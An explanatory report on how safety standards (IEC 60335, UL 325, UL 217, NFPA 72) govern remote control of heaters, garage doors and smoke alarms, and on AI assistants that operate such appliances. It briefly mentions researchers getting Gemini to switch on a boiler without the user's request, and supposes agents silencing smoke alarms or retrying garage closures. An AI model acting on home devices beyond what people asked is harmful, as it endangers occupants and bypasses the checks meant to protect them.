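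Harvia also exempts heaters above 20 kilowatts from the safety switch. These heaters are no less likely to ignite a towel, but the IEC standard covers only heaters up to 20 kilowatts.

In the United States, sauna heaters come under a separate standard, UL 875. The IEC's list of national differences includes several for the United States, such as a different test room and a different mass of rocks, but none for clause 19.101. That is only weak evidence that the two standards have the same requirements for remote starting, because UL 875 isn't a version of the IEC text. A European door-switch manual therefore may not describe what UL requires.

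### Why a thermostat is different

People have been adjusting their central heating by phone for years without going to the boiler first. Siemens presents mobile app control as an ordinary convenience in the manual for its RDS120 thermostat. IEC 60335-2-30 doesn't cover central heating systems.

A thermostat already starts the boiler many times on a cold day with nobody watching, so the boiler has to be safe without supervision. It typically has a limit control that stops it if the water gets too hot, and a gas boiler also has a flame detector that closes the gas valve if the flame goes out. A phone command changes only the target temperature, and these protective controls work as before. The boiler stays in one place, and the water in the radiators is normally well below boiling point, which is too cool to set fire to a towel left on one.

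An AI assistant that switches on a boiler by mistake will therefore mostly waste fuel. The danger is greater if the thermostat controls an electric baseboard heater, which can get much hotter than a water radiator and often sits beneath curtains. If someone lowered the thermostat for the summer and pushed a sofa against the heater, a remote command in October could endanger them, though an ordinary thermostat could also turn the heater on. The new edition of the underlying standard puts more emphasis on identifying hazards in connected systems, according to SIQ's *New Edition of EN IEC 60730-1:2024 + A11:2025 Released* (2025), a Slovenian certifier's notice.

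Wrongly turning central heating off may be more serious than wrongly turning it on. An agent trying to save money while the owners are away could let the pipes freeze, or leave an elderly relative in a cold house. The boiler's limit control and flame detector don't prevent either. Many thermostats have a minimum temperature setting to protect against frost, which an agent should not be able to lower.

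## Garage doors that close with nobody watching

A garage door that closes at the wrong moment can trap and kill a child. US federal law therefore requires garage door openers to detect obstacles themselves, whoever sends the command. It also sets conditions for unattended closing, in which a timer or distant command closes the door when the person responsible may not see it. The opener must give a warning with light and sound for at least 5 seconds before the door moves, and must stop accepting unattended commands after two failed attempts. These rules come from UL 325, UL's standard for powered doors, gates and similar equipment.

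### Child deaths and the 1990 law

Between March 1982 and October 1992, automatic garage doors that failed to stop and reverse killed 54 children under 15 and seriously injured 37. These CPSC figures appear in a 2023 history of UL 325 by DASMA, the trade association for makers of garage doors and openers. Serious injuries usually outnumber deaths, so perhaps a door that stays down on a child is most often fatal, or perhaps many injuries went unreported.

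On October 5, 1988, two children died in separate accidents in the Minneapolis area. A Minnesota lawyer then campaigned for legislation and contacted Colin Willmott of the opener manufacturer Chamberlain. Willmott involved the industry's trade association. President George H. W. Bush signed the federal law in November 1990.

Congress adopted UL's requirements and set a procedure for updating them. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018), a notice updating the federal rule, explains the procedure. UL must notify CPSC when it revises the entrapment provisions of UL 325, and the revision becomes part of the federal rule unless CPSC objects within 30 days that it doesn't serve the law's purpose. A private committee can therefore change federal law if CPSC doesn't object. However, according to CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004), CPSC staff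 take part in the committee's work and hear about proposals early.

The rule, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (16 CFR part 1211), covers openers made since January 1, 1993 for buildings that house one to four families. In 2018, CPSC staff counted 19 companies selling openers in the United States, and all of them reportedly complied.

DASMA says deaths and serious injuries from child entrapment have fallen to "nearly zero" since 1993 for doors with properly installed photoelectric sensors. It gives no figures, and the claim doesn't cover doors whose sensors are missing or badly installed. Older openers also remain in use. DASMA's *Federal and State Residential Garage Door Operator Legislation Guidelines* (2024) explain that federal law restricts only manufacture, so dealers in most states may still sell, install and repair openers from before 1993.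 Minnesota, New York and California have banned the sale and installation of openers that don't comply.

### What protects people under any closing door

If a closing door hits something, the opener must start to reverse the door within 2 seconds and then open it fully. To test this, a laboratory puts a solid object 1 inch high on the floor under the door and runs 50 cycles, with any adjustable force at its most severe setting. The test limits how long the door may press on the object but not how hard it may press.

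Most openers therefore also have a photoelectric sensor, which shines a beam of light across the bottom of the doorway. If something breaks the beam while the door is closing, the door reverses without having to touch it. If something is already blocking the beam, the open door will not close. The laboratory tests the sensor with a white board 6 inches high and with a rod nearly 2 inches thick that swings through the beam, roughly as a child's leg might.

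Manufacturers may instead use an edge sensor, a strip along the bottom of the door that must react to a force of 15 pounds or less. Some doors and openers sold as a single system may use built-in force sensing, and for these the rule does limit how hard the door can press.

The opener must check at least once in every closing that the sensor is present and working, since somebody may have unplugged it. If the check fails, a closing door has to go back up, and an open door may come down no more than a foot. The opener may also let someone close the door by holding down a control within sight of it. An opener with no sensor must work this way, and its handheld remote may only open the door. In 1993, the rule already prevented people from remotely closing a door that had no sensor.

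The opener must also reopen the door if it hasn't reached the floor within 30 seconds, in case the opener fails to detect that the door has hit something. The rule allows an opener to instead track the door's position to within an inch and reverse the door if its movement differs from the normal pattern, although CPSC's 2018 notice describes the "30-second clock" as compulsory for every opener.

The last protection is a red handle that disconnects the door from the opener. When the door is pressing on an obstruction, a pull of no more than 50 pounds must be enough to release it. This is the only one of the protections that needs a person present. The handle is also a security risk. In 2015, news stories advised homeowners to disable it with a zip tie to deter burglars, and DASMA and UL responded with a list of other ways to secure a garage.

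Apart from the handle, these protections work equally well when an AI agent sends the command. The beam detects a child who is under the door now, whereas an oven's remote setting shows only that somebody once gave permission. But the sensors protect only against the door itself. They won't detect a toddler who is about to be shut in at the back of the garage, or a car that is still running, whose exhaust can kill in a closed garage.

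### The conditions for unattended closing

Greg Matias of Genie, which makes garage door openers, explained in a 2020 trade article that the industry treats closing by smartphone as unattended because the user could be at the office or "across the continent". Closing on a timer, such as an hour after the door opened, also counts as unattended. Closing with an ordinary handheld remote does not, even though a driver can press the button and leave without looking back.

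Section 1211.14 sets the federal conditions for unattended closing. Someone must first enable it with at least one intentional action, such as setting a switch on the motor unit or the wall control. If an accessory needs installation and setup, that work can count as the intentional action. Like the remote setting on an American oven, this permission never has to expire.

The rule prohibits unattended closing on one-piece and swinging doors. According to Matias, the permitted types are sectional doors, which bend to follow a curved track, and doors that slide sideways. The rule includes no explanation, but a one-piece door swings through space that a single beam across the doorway doesn't cover. Elsewhere, the rule requires extra sensors on one kind of one-piece door to detect objects in the door's path.

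**The alarm.** Before an unattended closing, the opener must sound an alarm and flash a light for at least 5 seconds. The requirements are fairly detailed:

| | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Loudness | 45 decibels at 10 feet in front of the device |
| Pitch | Between 700 and 3,400 hertz |
| Pattern | Continuous, or 4 to 5 pulses a second |
| Light | As bright as a 40-watt incandescent bulb, or 360 lumens |
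| Flashing | At least once a second, with each flash lasting 0.1 to 0.9 seconds |

Forty-five decibels is quieter than ordinary conversation, which is around 60. In open space, the sound level *L* at a distance of *r* feet would be

*L* = 45 − 20 log₁₀(*r*/10),

or about 39 decibels at 20 feet. Reflections from the walls would make it somewhat louder in a garage, and the rule separately says that the alarm must be audible there. Even so, someone using a power saw could easily miss an alarm that only just met the minimum. The flashing light is more likely to get their attention, if they are facing it.

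A five-second warning gives someone in the doorway enough time to step aside. But an adult takes about five seconds to walk 20 feet, so someone who heads for the exit from the back of the garage would arrive just as the door began to move. A child might run for the exit. The door therefore still needs the beam and the contact reversal after the warning ends.

**Local controls.** If anyone presses the wall button, a handheld remote or a keypad during the warning, the opener must cancel the unattended closing. If someone presses one while the door is coming down, the opener must stop the door and may also reverse it. The IEC rule similarly gives an appliance's own controls priority over remote ones, but here a handheld remote has priority too.

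If an entrapment protection device stops and reverses an unattended door, the opener may try once more to close it unattended. After two attempts, it must suspend unattended closing. Matias calls this the "2-strike lockout" and says it is meant to stop someone far away from repeatedly sending the door down when that is unsafe.

To end the lockout, someone must use a control other than the one that sent the unattended command, so tapping the app again doesn't count. The rule calls for a "renewed, intended input" through, for example, the wall control, a wireless remote or a keypad. But the person doesn't have to clear the doorway or even look at it, so they could press a remote from the driveway without knowing why the door had stayed open.

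### A bicycle falls across the doorway

An owner who has left home taps "close" on a phone. The doorway is clear, but a child's bicycle is leaning against the frame. In this example the door is 7 feet high and moves at 7 inches a second, so it takes 12 seconds to close fully.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The opener receives the command. The alarm sounds and the light flashes. |
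| 5 seconds | The door starts to come down. |
| 11 seconds | The door is halfway down when the bicycle falls and blocks the beam. The opener reverses the door. |
| About 17 seconds | The door is fully open again. The opener may make one more unattended attempt. |
| 60 seconds | The owner taps "close" again. The bicycle is still blocking the beam, so the door stays open. |
| 90 seconds | The owner tries a third time. The opener ignores the command because it is locked out. |
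| That evening | Someone comes home, moves the bicycle and presses the wall button. The door closes, and the phone works again. |

The rule sets no minimum wait between the two attempts, but each unattended movement needs its own 5-second warning. If the bicycle had rolled clear at 50 seconds, the opener would have sounded the alarm again at 60 and started the door at 65.

It is less clear whether the failed command at 60 seconds counts as a second attempt. The rule refers to a door that is "travelling in the closing direction" when a device reverses it, and this door never left the top. Matias describes the lockout more broadly, as applying when an obstruction keeps the door from fully closing after two attempts. On the narrow reading, the owner could keep tapping while the bicycle blocked the beam. Those taps would be harmless because the door couldn't move, but a later tap could close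 it if somebody moved the bicycle.

The lockout matters more if the beam misses the bicycle. Someone might leave it upright across the threshold, with one wheel on each side. The beam has to be low enough to detect a 6-inch board, so it could pass between the wheels and under the frame. The door would come down onto the saddle, press on it for up to 2 seconds and reverse. A second command would have the same result. Without a lockout, software that retried every minute could bring the door down on the bicycle hundreds of times overnight.

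After the lockout, the garage stays open until somebody comes home, which may let a burglar in. The rule treats an open garage as less serious than a door that keeps closing on an obstacle nobody can see.

### How unattended closing became legal

In the summer of 2006, someone who wanted to sell automatic closing devices asked DASMA's technical columnist about safety. Hetzel (2006) replied in *Installing “Unattended Operation” GDO Devices* that DASMA and UL both considered such devices noncompliant with UL 325. He advised installing only compliant products until UL changed the standard, and said DASMA was working with UL on new wording.

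The new wording came around 2009. According to DASMA's history, its members worked closely with UL in mid-2009 on provisions for timers, internet connections and other smart controls. Alarm.com's *What are the UL requirements for remote operation of residential garage doors* also dates the revision that allowed unattended closing to 2009. It lists three of the conditions: a sectional door, the 5-second warning and a second protection system such as a photoelectric sensor. It doesn't mention the lockout, which UL may have added then or later. CPSC's 2018 update changed other parts of section 1211.14 but not the lockout, so the lockout was already in the federal rule by then.

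UL allowed remote commands for garage doors only with a new alarm in addition to the existing sensors. For ovens, it later replaced an automatic check with a warning in the manual.

### Controllers that owners add later

Many people connect an existing opener to the internet by adding a small controller. In December 2016, UL added a section on these accessories to its standard, and CPSC put it into the federal rule in 2018. Intertek gave manufacturers until August 1, 2018 to bring products it had already certified into compliance.

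An add-on may use the opener's alarm or supply its own. If any part of the alarm is separate from both the controller and the main opener, the controller must check before each movement that the light and the sound are connected and working. The 5-second warning and the two-attempt limit apply to add-ons as they do to built-in systems.

Some add-ons can't detect which way the door will move, because many openers have a single button for both opening and closing, and a simple add-on only imitates a press. These add-ons must give the 5-second warning before any movement, including opening.

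The add-on must not interfere with the opener's entrapment protection. The rule treats a device that sends only a brief start signal as meeting this requirement, because the opener then controls the closing itself. This is reasonable if the opener has a working sensor, but an opener from 1985 may not have one.

The rule therefore restricts add-ons to openers that have the required protections, and gives manufacturers four ways to comply. The add-on can be incompatible with unsafe openers, work only with particular models, supply the missing protection itself, or carry a label such as "For use only with garage door operators complying with UL 325, manufactured after 1993". An owner who hasn't read the label can still connect the device to an older opener. Matias considers external devices the most likely to be misused, and warns against fitting them to openers without photoelectric sensors.

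An add-on could also weaken the lockout on an opener that already has its own app. If the add-on is wired to the wall button's terminals, the opener may not be able to distinguish its signal from a press of the button. After two failed attempts through the built-in app, the opener might then treat a command from the add-on as the local input that ends the lockout. The add-on has to count its own failed attempts, but the rule doesn't address a door with two separate controllers.

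General-purpose relays are a bigger gap. A hobbyist can wire a cheap Wi-Fi relay to the same terminals and let a home hub or an AI agent operate it. The relay's maker may never have mentioned garages, so a laboratory would have no reason to test it for an alarm or a lockout. As with a heater on a smart plug, the only remaining protections are those built into the older machine. An opener made since 1993 is much better protected than a heater, because its beam and contact reversal still work.

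Since 2018, CPSC has changed some details of the edge sensor tests but not the federal text on add-ons or unattended closing. DASMA's list of later changes to UL 325 itself runs to February 2023, and the most recent entries seem to concern gates.

### Opening the door from a distance

Section 1211.14 sets conditions only for closing. An agent can open the garage at three in the morning without a warning and without anyone first giving permission at the opener, unless the command goes through an add-on that can't determine which way the door will move.

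A rising door is less likely to crush anyone because it moves away from the people beneath it, but it could still lift a child who was holding on. For doors and openers that rely on built-in force sensing, the laboratory applies a 44-pound weight to the rising door, which must stop within 2 seconds.

The greater danger in opening a garage remotely is burglary. The garage may contain tools and bicycles, and many people leave the door between it and the house unlocked. UL 325 covers injuries from moving doors and leaves burglary to manufacturers and software companies. Some of them require a spoken code before a voice assistant will move the door.

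A timer that closes the door after an hour would limit the damage from a mistaken opening, but it would add another unattended closing. If something blocked the doorway, the timer would be locked out too, and the garage would stay open.

### The IEC's rules for garage doors

Part 1 exempts door motors from needing a manual setting before they accept remote commands. This exemption is easier to understand alongside IEC 60335-2-95, the Part 2 for residential garage doors that move vertically, which has its own tests for trapping.

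The IEC made entrapment protection compulsory on every door in 2011, 18 years after the Americans required sensors. The 2012 Australian and New Zealand edition of the standard, published by Standards New Zealand, adopts the IEC's 2011 text, and its foreword lists a requirement to fit an entrapment protection device among the changes from the previous edition.

The IEC's test was more demanding in that it placed obstacles above the floor as well as on it. Under a 2004 amendment, available from iTeh Standards and since replaced, the laboratory first put a block 10 centimeters high on the floor, and the door had to stay still or move up. The laboratory then raised the block in steps, nearly to the top of the doorway. At each height, a door with non-contact sensors had to stop within 5 centimeters or reverse without touching the block. An American beam has to detect the test board only on the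 floor. A single low beam would miss the bicycle standing across the threshold, and would fail the IEC's test at the higher positions. A manufacturer could avoid that test by using contact sensing, but the amendment then limited the door's closing force.

The IEC also defines an "automatic drive" as one that moves the door in at least one direction "without intentional activation by the user", and its 2023 edition keeps that wording. A drive that closes the door on a timer clearly fits. One that closes it only when someone taps a phone arguably doesn't, because the tap is intentional. If an AI agent decides by itself to close the door, the drive probably counts as automatic.

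Ordinary and automatic drives need different instructions and warning labels. According to the IEC's 2019 edition, the instructions for an ordinary drive must tell the user to watch the moving door and keep people away until it stops. Someone closing the door by phone from the office can't do that. For an automatic drive, the IEC drops this instruction, and a label must warn people to keep away because the door "may operate unexpectedly". A manufacturer whose app lets agents close the door would be safer treating the drive as automatic, since it can't know who or what will send the command.

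Another clause, 20.101, requires drives to prevent doors from "closing unexpectedly during normal use". This was presumably about doors that drop or drift down, rather than commands the user didn't expect, because the 2004 test for it began by switching off any automatic operation.

The strongest evidence of an IEC rule on phone control comes from Australia and New Zealand. The opener maker Merlin reports that a November 2018 amendment to the local standard refers directly to infrared safety beams for openers controlled by smart devices, with a transition period that ended in November 2020. Merlin sells such beams, so it has an interest in the rule, but the foreword supports part of its account. According to the foreword, the 2018 amendment adopts a 2017 IEC amendment. The foreword lists no national changes specific to garage doors, so the requirement for beams probably comes from the IEC.

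In Australia, a garage door closed in other ways may not need a beam. BND's *Australian Garage Door Safety Standards Compliance*, a trade guide, says installers must use one if the closing force at the bottom of the door exceeds 400 newtons, about the weight of 40 kilograms. A door that closes with less force can rely on reversing when it touches something. If Merlin is right, that same door needs a beam once its owner can close it by phone.

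An American opener would also need a sensor before anyone could close it by phone, and would have to sound an alarm and lock itself after two failures. Only the paid text of Part 2-95 can confirm whether the IEC also requires an alarm or a lockout. Standards Australia's *AS/NZS 60335.2.95:2024* (2024) keeps the 2020 edition current until November 29, 2027, which gives Australian manufacturers some time to adapt to the latest version.

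## Smoke alarms and remote silencing

Turning an oven or heater off remotely is nearly always safe, so the standards restrict that command least. Turning a smoke alarm off is dangerous because people may sleep through a fire. Under UL 217, the American standard for smoke alarms, a silencing command may therefore make the alarm less sensitive for up to 10 minutes, but it may not switch the alarm off. A phone may send the command if the user confirms that they are near the alarm and have checked for smoke.

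### What a hush does

UL 217 requires every smoke alarm to have a hush, a way to silence it temporarily while it is sounding. The main clause, 13.1, appears in Intertek's notice on the revision of October 2022, which applied to existing certificates from June 30, 2025. While hushed, the alarm must give a distinctive sound or light, and afterwards it must return to normal by itself. This automatic return protects people if the program that sent the command crashes, as an oven's preset running time does.

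Manufacturers can set the hush period shorter than the ten-minute maximum. On one Kidde alarm, it lasts about 7 minutes, with a chirp every 30 to 40 seconds.

Laboratories measure smoke by how much light it blocks over a distance of one foot. In UL's example, an alarm with a minimum sensitivity of 4 percent per foot may drop to 5 percent per foot during a hush. If smoke blocks a fraction *o* of the light in each foot, the fraction that gets through *d* feet is

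*T* = (1 − *o*)^*d*.

Over 10 feet, about 66 percent of the light gets through at the first level and 60 percent at the second, so the difference is small. This alarm must sound in smoke that blocks more than 5 percent of the light per foot, even if someone has hushed it.

A growing fire will therefore override the hush after a delay. If the smoke is at *s* percent per foot when someone silences the alarm, and rises by *r* each minute, the delay is

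*t* = (5 − *s*) / *r*.

If smoke is at 4.2 percent and rises by 0.4 percentage points a minute, the alarm would sound again after 2 minutes. That is a substantial loss, because UL estimates that people have three to four minutes to escape a modern house fire. The delay could be longer for more sensitive alarms, because UL bases the limit on the least sensitive alarms in a manufacturer's range. An alarm that normally sounds at 2 percent could apparently also stay silent until smoke reaches 5 percent.

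Canada's standard has the same 10-minute maximum but a stricter limit on how much smoke a hushed alarm may ignore. According to Intertek's reproduction of the standard, hushing may not make an alarm less sensitive than the manufacturer's minimum setting, which would be 4 percent in UL's example. The American clause seems to have had the same limit until 2022. The looser American limit makes hushing more likely to work on smoke from burnt toast, but it also makes a hushed alarm slightly slower to sound in a fire.

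Clause 13.1 doesn't limit how often someone may use the hush, and Kidde tells owners they can repeat it until the air clears. An AI agent told to stop the noise could keep an alarm at reduced sensitivity all night, but it couldn't keep the alarm quiet in thick smoke.

### Silencing an alarm by phone

Every alarm must have a hush feature, but silencing by phone is optional. Under clause 13.5, reproduced in an earlier notice from Intertek, a manufacturer that offers phone silencing must ask users to confirm on the phone that they are physically close to the alarm that detected the smoke and have checked there for smoke or fire. The instructions must also explain this check.

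The timing is better than for an oven because the user has to confirm the check each time, whereas someone may have enabled an oven's remote operation months earlier. But clause 13.5 requires only this confirmation, so someone at the office, or an agent that can operate the app, can tap "OK" without having looked.

UL also restricts the alarm's radio, and gives manufacturers three options:

- a weak signal, no stronger than 94 decibels relative to a microvolt per meter, measured 3 meters away;
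- a transmitter of up to 1 watt, within federal limits;
- a test showing that the range in the open is no more than 300 meters.

These options differ enormously. A field of *E* volts per meter at a distance of *d* meters corresponds to a radiated power of roughly

*P* = (*Ed*)² / 30.

The weak signal is 0.05 volts per meter, which corresponds to less than a thousandth of a watt. The second option allows over a thousand times as much power, and the third would reach the neighbors' houses.

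None of the three establishes where a command came from. If the alarm connects to a home router, the radio link may be only 10 meters long while the person using the app is in another country. The clauses Intertek reproduces don't explicitly ban silencing an alarm from outside the home, although a user who is away can't truthfully confirm being near it.

When alarms are interconnected, smoke in the kitchen also sets off the alarms in the bedrooms. If the kitchen smoke is too thick for a hush to work there, UL still allows the other alarms to go quiet for up to 10 minutes. The clause lists a phone among the ways to silence interconnected alarms, so an app could apparently do this. Someone asleep behind two closed doors might then not hear the kitchen alarm, which would still be sounding. Smoke reaching the bedroom would set off the alarm there and all the others again, but by then the hallway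 might be full of smoke.

### Commands from outside the home

NFPA 72, the National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, is a model code that directly addresses remote commands. It covers alarm systems in which separate detectors report to a control unit, such as a home security panel. Clause 29.10.6.10, in committee papers from NFPA (2022), prevents anyone outside the premises from silencing or resetting the control unit for at least 4 minutes after a fire alarm begins. In its first draft of the next edition, the committee agreed to apply the same delay to carbon monoxide alarms.

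UL expects people to have about four minutes to get out, so the panel keeps sounding through the most important period, whatever commands the owner or an agent sends. After that, the clause itself no longer prevents remote silencing, even if nobody has checked for a fire. The clause also doesn't cover a stand-alone smoke alarm with its own app.

The security company SimpliSafe is stricter and doesn't let customers cancel a smoke alarm from its app. It says UL regulations prohibit remote cancellation. UL 217 allows some silencing by phone, so SimpliSafe may be referring to a different UL standard, such as the one for household control units, or describing the rules loosely. Customers can instead enter a PIN on the keypad at home, or cancel when the company's monitoring staff call the first person on their contact list. That person could be away from home, so SimpliSafe does allow remote cancellation,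 but only in a conversation with its staff.

### How Nest Protect checks that a phone is close

Google's Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, doesn't rely on the user's word alone. According to Google's *Silence Nest Protect*, the app works only within a few feet of the alarm that first detected the problem:

1. The phone receives an alert naming the type of danger and the room. If the owner has a Nest camera at home, the alert can include a picture.
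2. If it is safe, the owner walks to that alarm and checks the room.
3. The owner taps a yellow "Silence" button. If the phone is too far away or the smoke is too thick, the button turns red and the app can't silence the alarm.
4. The owner holds down a larger button for about 2 seconds, until the app confirms that the alarm is silent.

The alarm detects the phone by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Someone at the office would find this much harder to get around than a question on a screen, but it doesn't measure distance exactly. Google suggests that owners find the approximate range by walking around with the phone and trying to run a test. Radio also passes through floors, so a phone in the room above might be close enough. The check locates only the phone, so a phone left charging in the kitchen would pass even if its owner were elsewhere.

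| | What UL 217 requires | What Nest Protect does |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing by phone | Optional | Offers it on second-generation alarms; owners can turn it off |
| Being near the alarm | The user confirms it | The phone must be within Bluetooth range |
| Checking for smoke | The user confirms it | The Google Home app asks the user to check the room and tap "OK" |
| Thick smoke | The alarm must still sound | The app can't silence the alarm |

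Google's current page no longer includes the level at which smoke becomes too thick. In an older copy, Google put it at 4 percent obscuration and called this an industry rule. That matches the Canadian limit in UL's example, but UL's newer text would allow 5 percent.

Nest Protect users can't silence the chirp of a low battery or failed sensor, or a false alarm caused by dust or steam, until they fix the problem. Carbon monoxide alarms come under a different standard, UL 2034, and the app can silence them only three times while the gas stays at emergency levels. After that, Google tells people to move to fresh air. It says they can still silence the alarm with its button, but elsewhere on the same page it says the button won't work above a legal limit. A person poisoned by carbon monoxide may be too confused to judge the danger, so it makes sense to limit how often they can silence the alarm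 from a phone.

### The recall of the wave gesture

An earlier Nest feature shows that requiring people to be near an alarm isn't enough to make silencing it safe. Nest Wave let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm instead of climbing on a chair. Nest Labs shipped the alarms with the feature switched on.

In April 2014, Nest stopped selling the alarm because its laboratory tests had shown that people could trigger the wave gesture unintentionally, according to ACHR News' *April 4, 2014* (2014). If a person ran from a fire or beat the flames with a towel, the sensor might register the movement as a wave to silence the alarm, which might then not sound immediately.

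The official recall followed on May 21. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) covers about 440,000 alarms, which shops had sold since November 2013 for around $130 each. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage, so the recall was based on the laboratory tests.

Nest repaired the alarms with an automatic update that disabled the gesture. Owners who had never connected their alarms to the internet had to do so to receive the update. CPSC also listed a refund as a remedy.

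The ninth edition of UL 217, from 2020, now has its own rules for such updates. An update that arrives during a fire must not interfere with detecting smoke or sounding the alarm. If an update changes the alarm threshold or how the alarm detects smoke, the laboratory has to run the sensitivity and fire tests on the updated alarm. An update to only the Bluetooth check would change neither, so this clause wouldn't require new fire tests, even though the update could let people silence the alarm from much farther away.

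### The alarm that replaced Nest Protect

Google has discontinued Nest Protect, and its *Nest Protect* page directs owners to First Alert's Smart Smoke & CO Alarm as a replacement. The new alarm connects to the internet over Wi-Fi and can interconnect with existing Nest Protects. Tom's Guide's *Google kills off Nest Protect, partners with First Alert for new smart* reports that the alarm gives an early warning of problems such as food left too long on the stove, and that the owner can silence this warning with a button on the alarm or in the app.

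Tom's Guide doesn't mention a Bluetooth check, and UL 217 doesn't require one. First Alert could meet clause 13.5 by asking users to confirm that they are nearby, so the new app might keep working when the phone leaves the house, unlike the Nest Protect's. At launch, the alarm worked only with Google Home and First Alert's own app. It didn't support Matter, so other companies' agents had fewer ways to reach it.

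### False alarms and missing batteries

UL requires a hush despite the risk of silencing a fire alarm, mainly because people who can't silence an alarm may disable it. UL, citing NFPA, says that nuisance alarms are the leading reason people disconnect smoke alarms. A hush is less dangerous than removing the battery because it ends within 10 minutes, while an alarm without a battery stays silent until someone puts one in.

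UL's statement explains why people disconnect alarms, but doesn't show how many would leave the battery in if silencing were easier. The benefit of a hush depends on that number. Suppose a fraction *f* of homes would have a disabled alarm without a hush, and a smaller fraction *g* would have one with it. Suppose also that, in homes with a working alarm, people wrongly silence a fraction *m* of real fires for long enough to matter. More households get a useful warning with the hush if

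(1 − *g*)(1 − *m*) > 1 − *f*.

As an invented example, if a hush feature cut the share of homes with disabled alarms from 10 percent to 6 percent, it would be worthwhile as long as people wrongly silenced the alarm in fewer than about 4 percent of fires. The real rate of wrongful silencing is probably low for a button on the alarm, because the person pressing it is usually standing in the room with the smoke.

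The case for silencing by phone is weaker. Most people can already reach the button with a broom handle or a chair, so an app would probably keep few additional batteries in alarms, except for people with high ceilings or limited mobility. It could also raise *m* considerably if it worked from outside the home. An app that works only near the alarm keeps most of the benefit for the people who need it and adds much less risk.

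Preventing false alarms avoids the trade-off, and American rules are moving in that direction. Since its eighth edition, UL 217 has included a cooking-smoke test to identify alarms that sound too readily. For alarms near a stove, NFPA at first accepted a hush feature as one way to deal with cooking smoke. It then set a date after which only alarms listed as resistant to cooking smoke would be accepted, and postponed that date from 2023 to January 1, 2025. The requirement applies where a state or city has adopted the code, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *UL Smoke Alarm Standards Required by 2025 NFPA Fire Alarm and Signaling* (2024).

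Some alarms have an extra sensor to detect cooking smoke and similar nuisances. Misidentifying a fire as cooking smoke could be dangerous, so the laboratory simulates the nuisance and then runs the fire tests while the sensor is responding to it.

An AI agent could make the same judgment from outside the alarm. It might hear the alarm through a smart speaker, see burning toast on a kitchen camera and send a hush command through the app. In July 2023, the NFPA committee noted that there were no NFPA, UL or industry requirements even for smart speakers that listen for alarms and alert a monitoring center. UL 217 tests the alarm's built-in nuisance sensor against real fires, but it has no such test for an agent that decides the smoke is only from toast.

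## AI assistants that operate home appliances

An AI agent has to send its commands, such as one to silence a smoke alarm it thinks was set off by toast, through a voice assistant, a home hub or the manufacturer's own service. This software passes on some of the appliance's safety rules and adds a few of its own. An agent can check whether someone has pressed an oven's remote start button to give permission, but it can't give that permission itself. Voice assistants often ask for a code before opening a garage door, though not before closing one. Neither protection covers boilers, and in 2025 researchers got Google's Gemini to switch one on without the user asking.

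### What the assistants can do

Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, a voice assistant that runs on its Gemini language models. Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes smart home controls among the free features and lists 20 countries with early access. Google (2026) still labeled the assistant "Early Access" in its release notes for June 8. A household that switches can't go back, and everyone in the home, including visitors and children, can use the new assistant immediately, though Google provides parental controls. The help page doesn't mention ovens, heaters or garage doors. Gemini's control over a particular oven depends on which functions the manufacturer has connected to Google Home and which commands the oven accepts.

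An update in May 2026 made Gemini for Home more like an agent. It became better at carrying out several requests at once, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. A user can therefore ask it in one sentence to preheat the oven, close the garage and warm the bedroom, though the three appliances involved have very different safety rules.

Google also let cameras start automations. The owner describes an event in ordinary words and chooses which cameras to use to detect it, according to Google's notes, which Droid Life (2026) reproduced. Google's examples include a raccoon near the trash bin and a car door left open. An owner could presumably have the garage door close whenever the car drives away. The door would then close without a command, once a model matched the camera image to the description. The cameras could be more useful for checking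 that an appliance is safe to start, for instance that there is no towel on a heater, but Google's examples all use them to trigger automations.

Alexa+ is Amazon's language-model version of Alexa. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 2026) reports that customers engage with Alexa two to three times more than before, and use it to control home devices and set up routines. Amazon has a separate set of commands for cooking appliances, including *Alexa.Cooking.TemperatureController Interface 3*, which lets people set the temperature of an oven or a sous-vide cooker. The oven must also allow remote operation, and the first step in Thermador's instructions, *Amazon Alexa*, is to make sure that remote start is active on the oven.

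The home hub Home Assistant lets owners connect a language model of their choice, which normally works through an interface called Assist. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes this interface as very limited, with no administrative tasks. To give their agents more freedom, the researchers wrote tools that used Home Assistant's general programming interface, which also manages automations and connections to other services. An agent's powers in a home can therefore depend more on the interface its owner chooses than on the model.

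General chatbots can also control home appliances through connectors. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving language models access to tools. Home Assistant offers one of these. A chatbot that someone uses for work email may therefore also control their bedroom heater.

Home Assistant has two similar menus for Home Connect ovens. Choosing an option under "Selected program" only selects the program, while choosing the same option under "Active program" starts it. An AI model that meant to prepare the oven for its owner could start it by using the wrong menu, though the oven would not start if nobody had enabled remote start.

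### A permission that software can't give itself

One oven owner tried to get around that refusal by sending a command from Home Assistant. The oven kept turning remote start off, and the owner's command to set the status back to "true" returned an error, according to the forum thread *Home Connect (Bosch) Integration help*. The *Home Connect Binding* documentation for openHAB, another hub, also marks the status as read-only.

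Home Connect also reports when someone is using the appliance by hand, such as opening the door or pressing a button, and it may refuse commands then. A user on Home Assistant's forum tried to trigger an automation by pressing a button on an oven or hood, but the automation failed with an error about "local actuated user intervention", apparently because the button press itself blocked the command.

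According to Home Connect, this status resets once nobody has touched the appliance for a few seconds. It can therefore block a command that arrives just as somebody presses Stop, but not a later retry.

To allow remote starts, Samsung tells owners to close the oven door and then tap Smart Control on the range. According to a Samsung manual hosted by ManualsHive, this permission ends when someone opens the door, presses Smart Control again or cancels the cooking, or when the cooking finishes. An agent can therefore start the oven only once before somebody has to return to it. Without the permission, a phone can still monitor the range or turn the oven off. These limits resemble the door rule that UL dropped in 2017.

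SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, passes the setting on to other software as a remote control status. veista's add-on, which connects SmartThings to Home Assistant, displays this status as a sensor, according to *Releases*. In the forum thread *Can cancel cycle but not start cycle*, the owner of a connected washer reports that it responded to a "stop" command but not to "run" until the owner found out how to turn on remote control.

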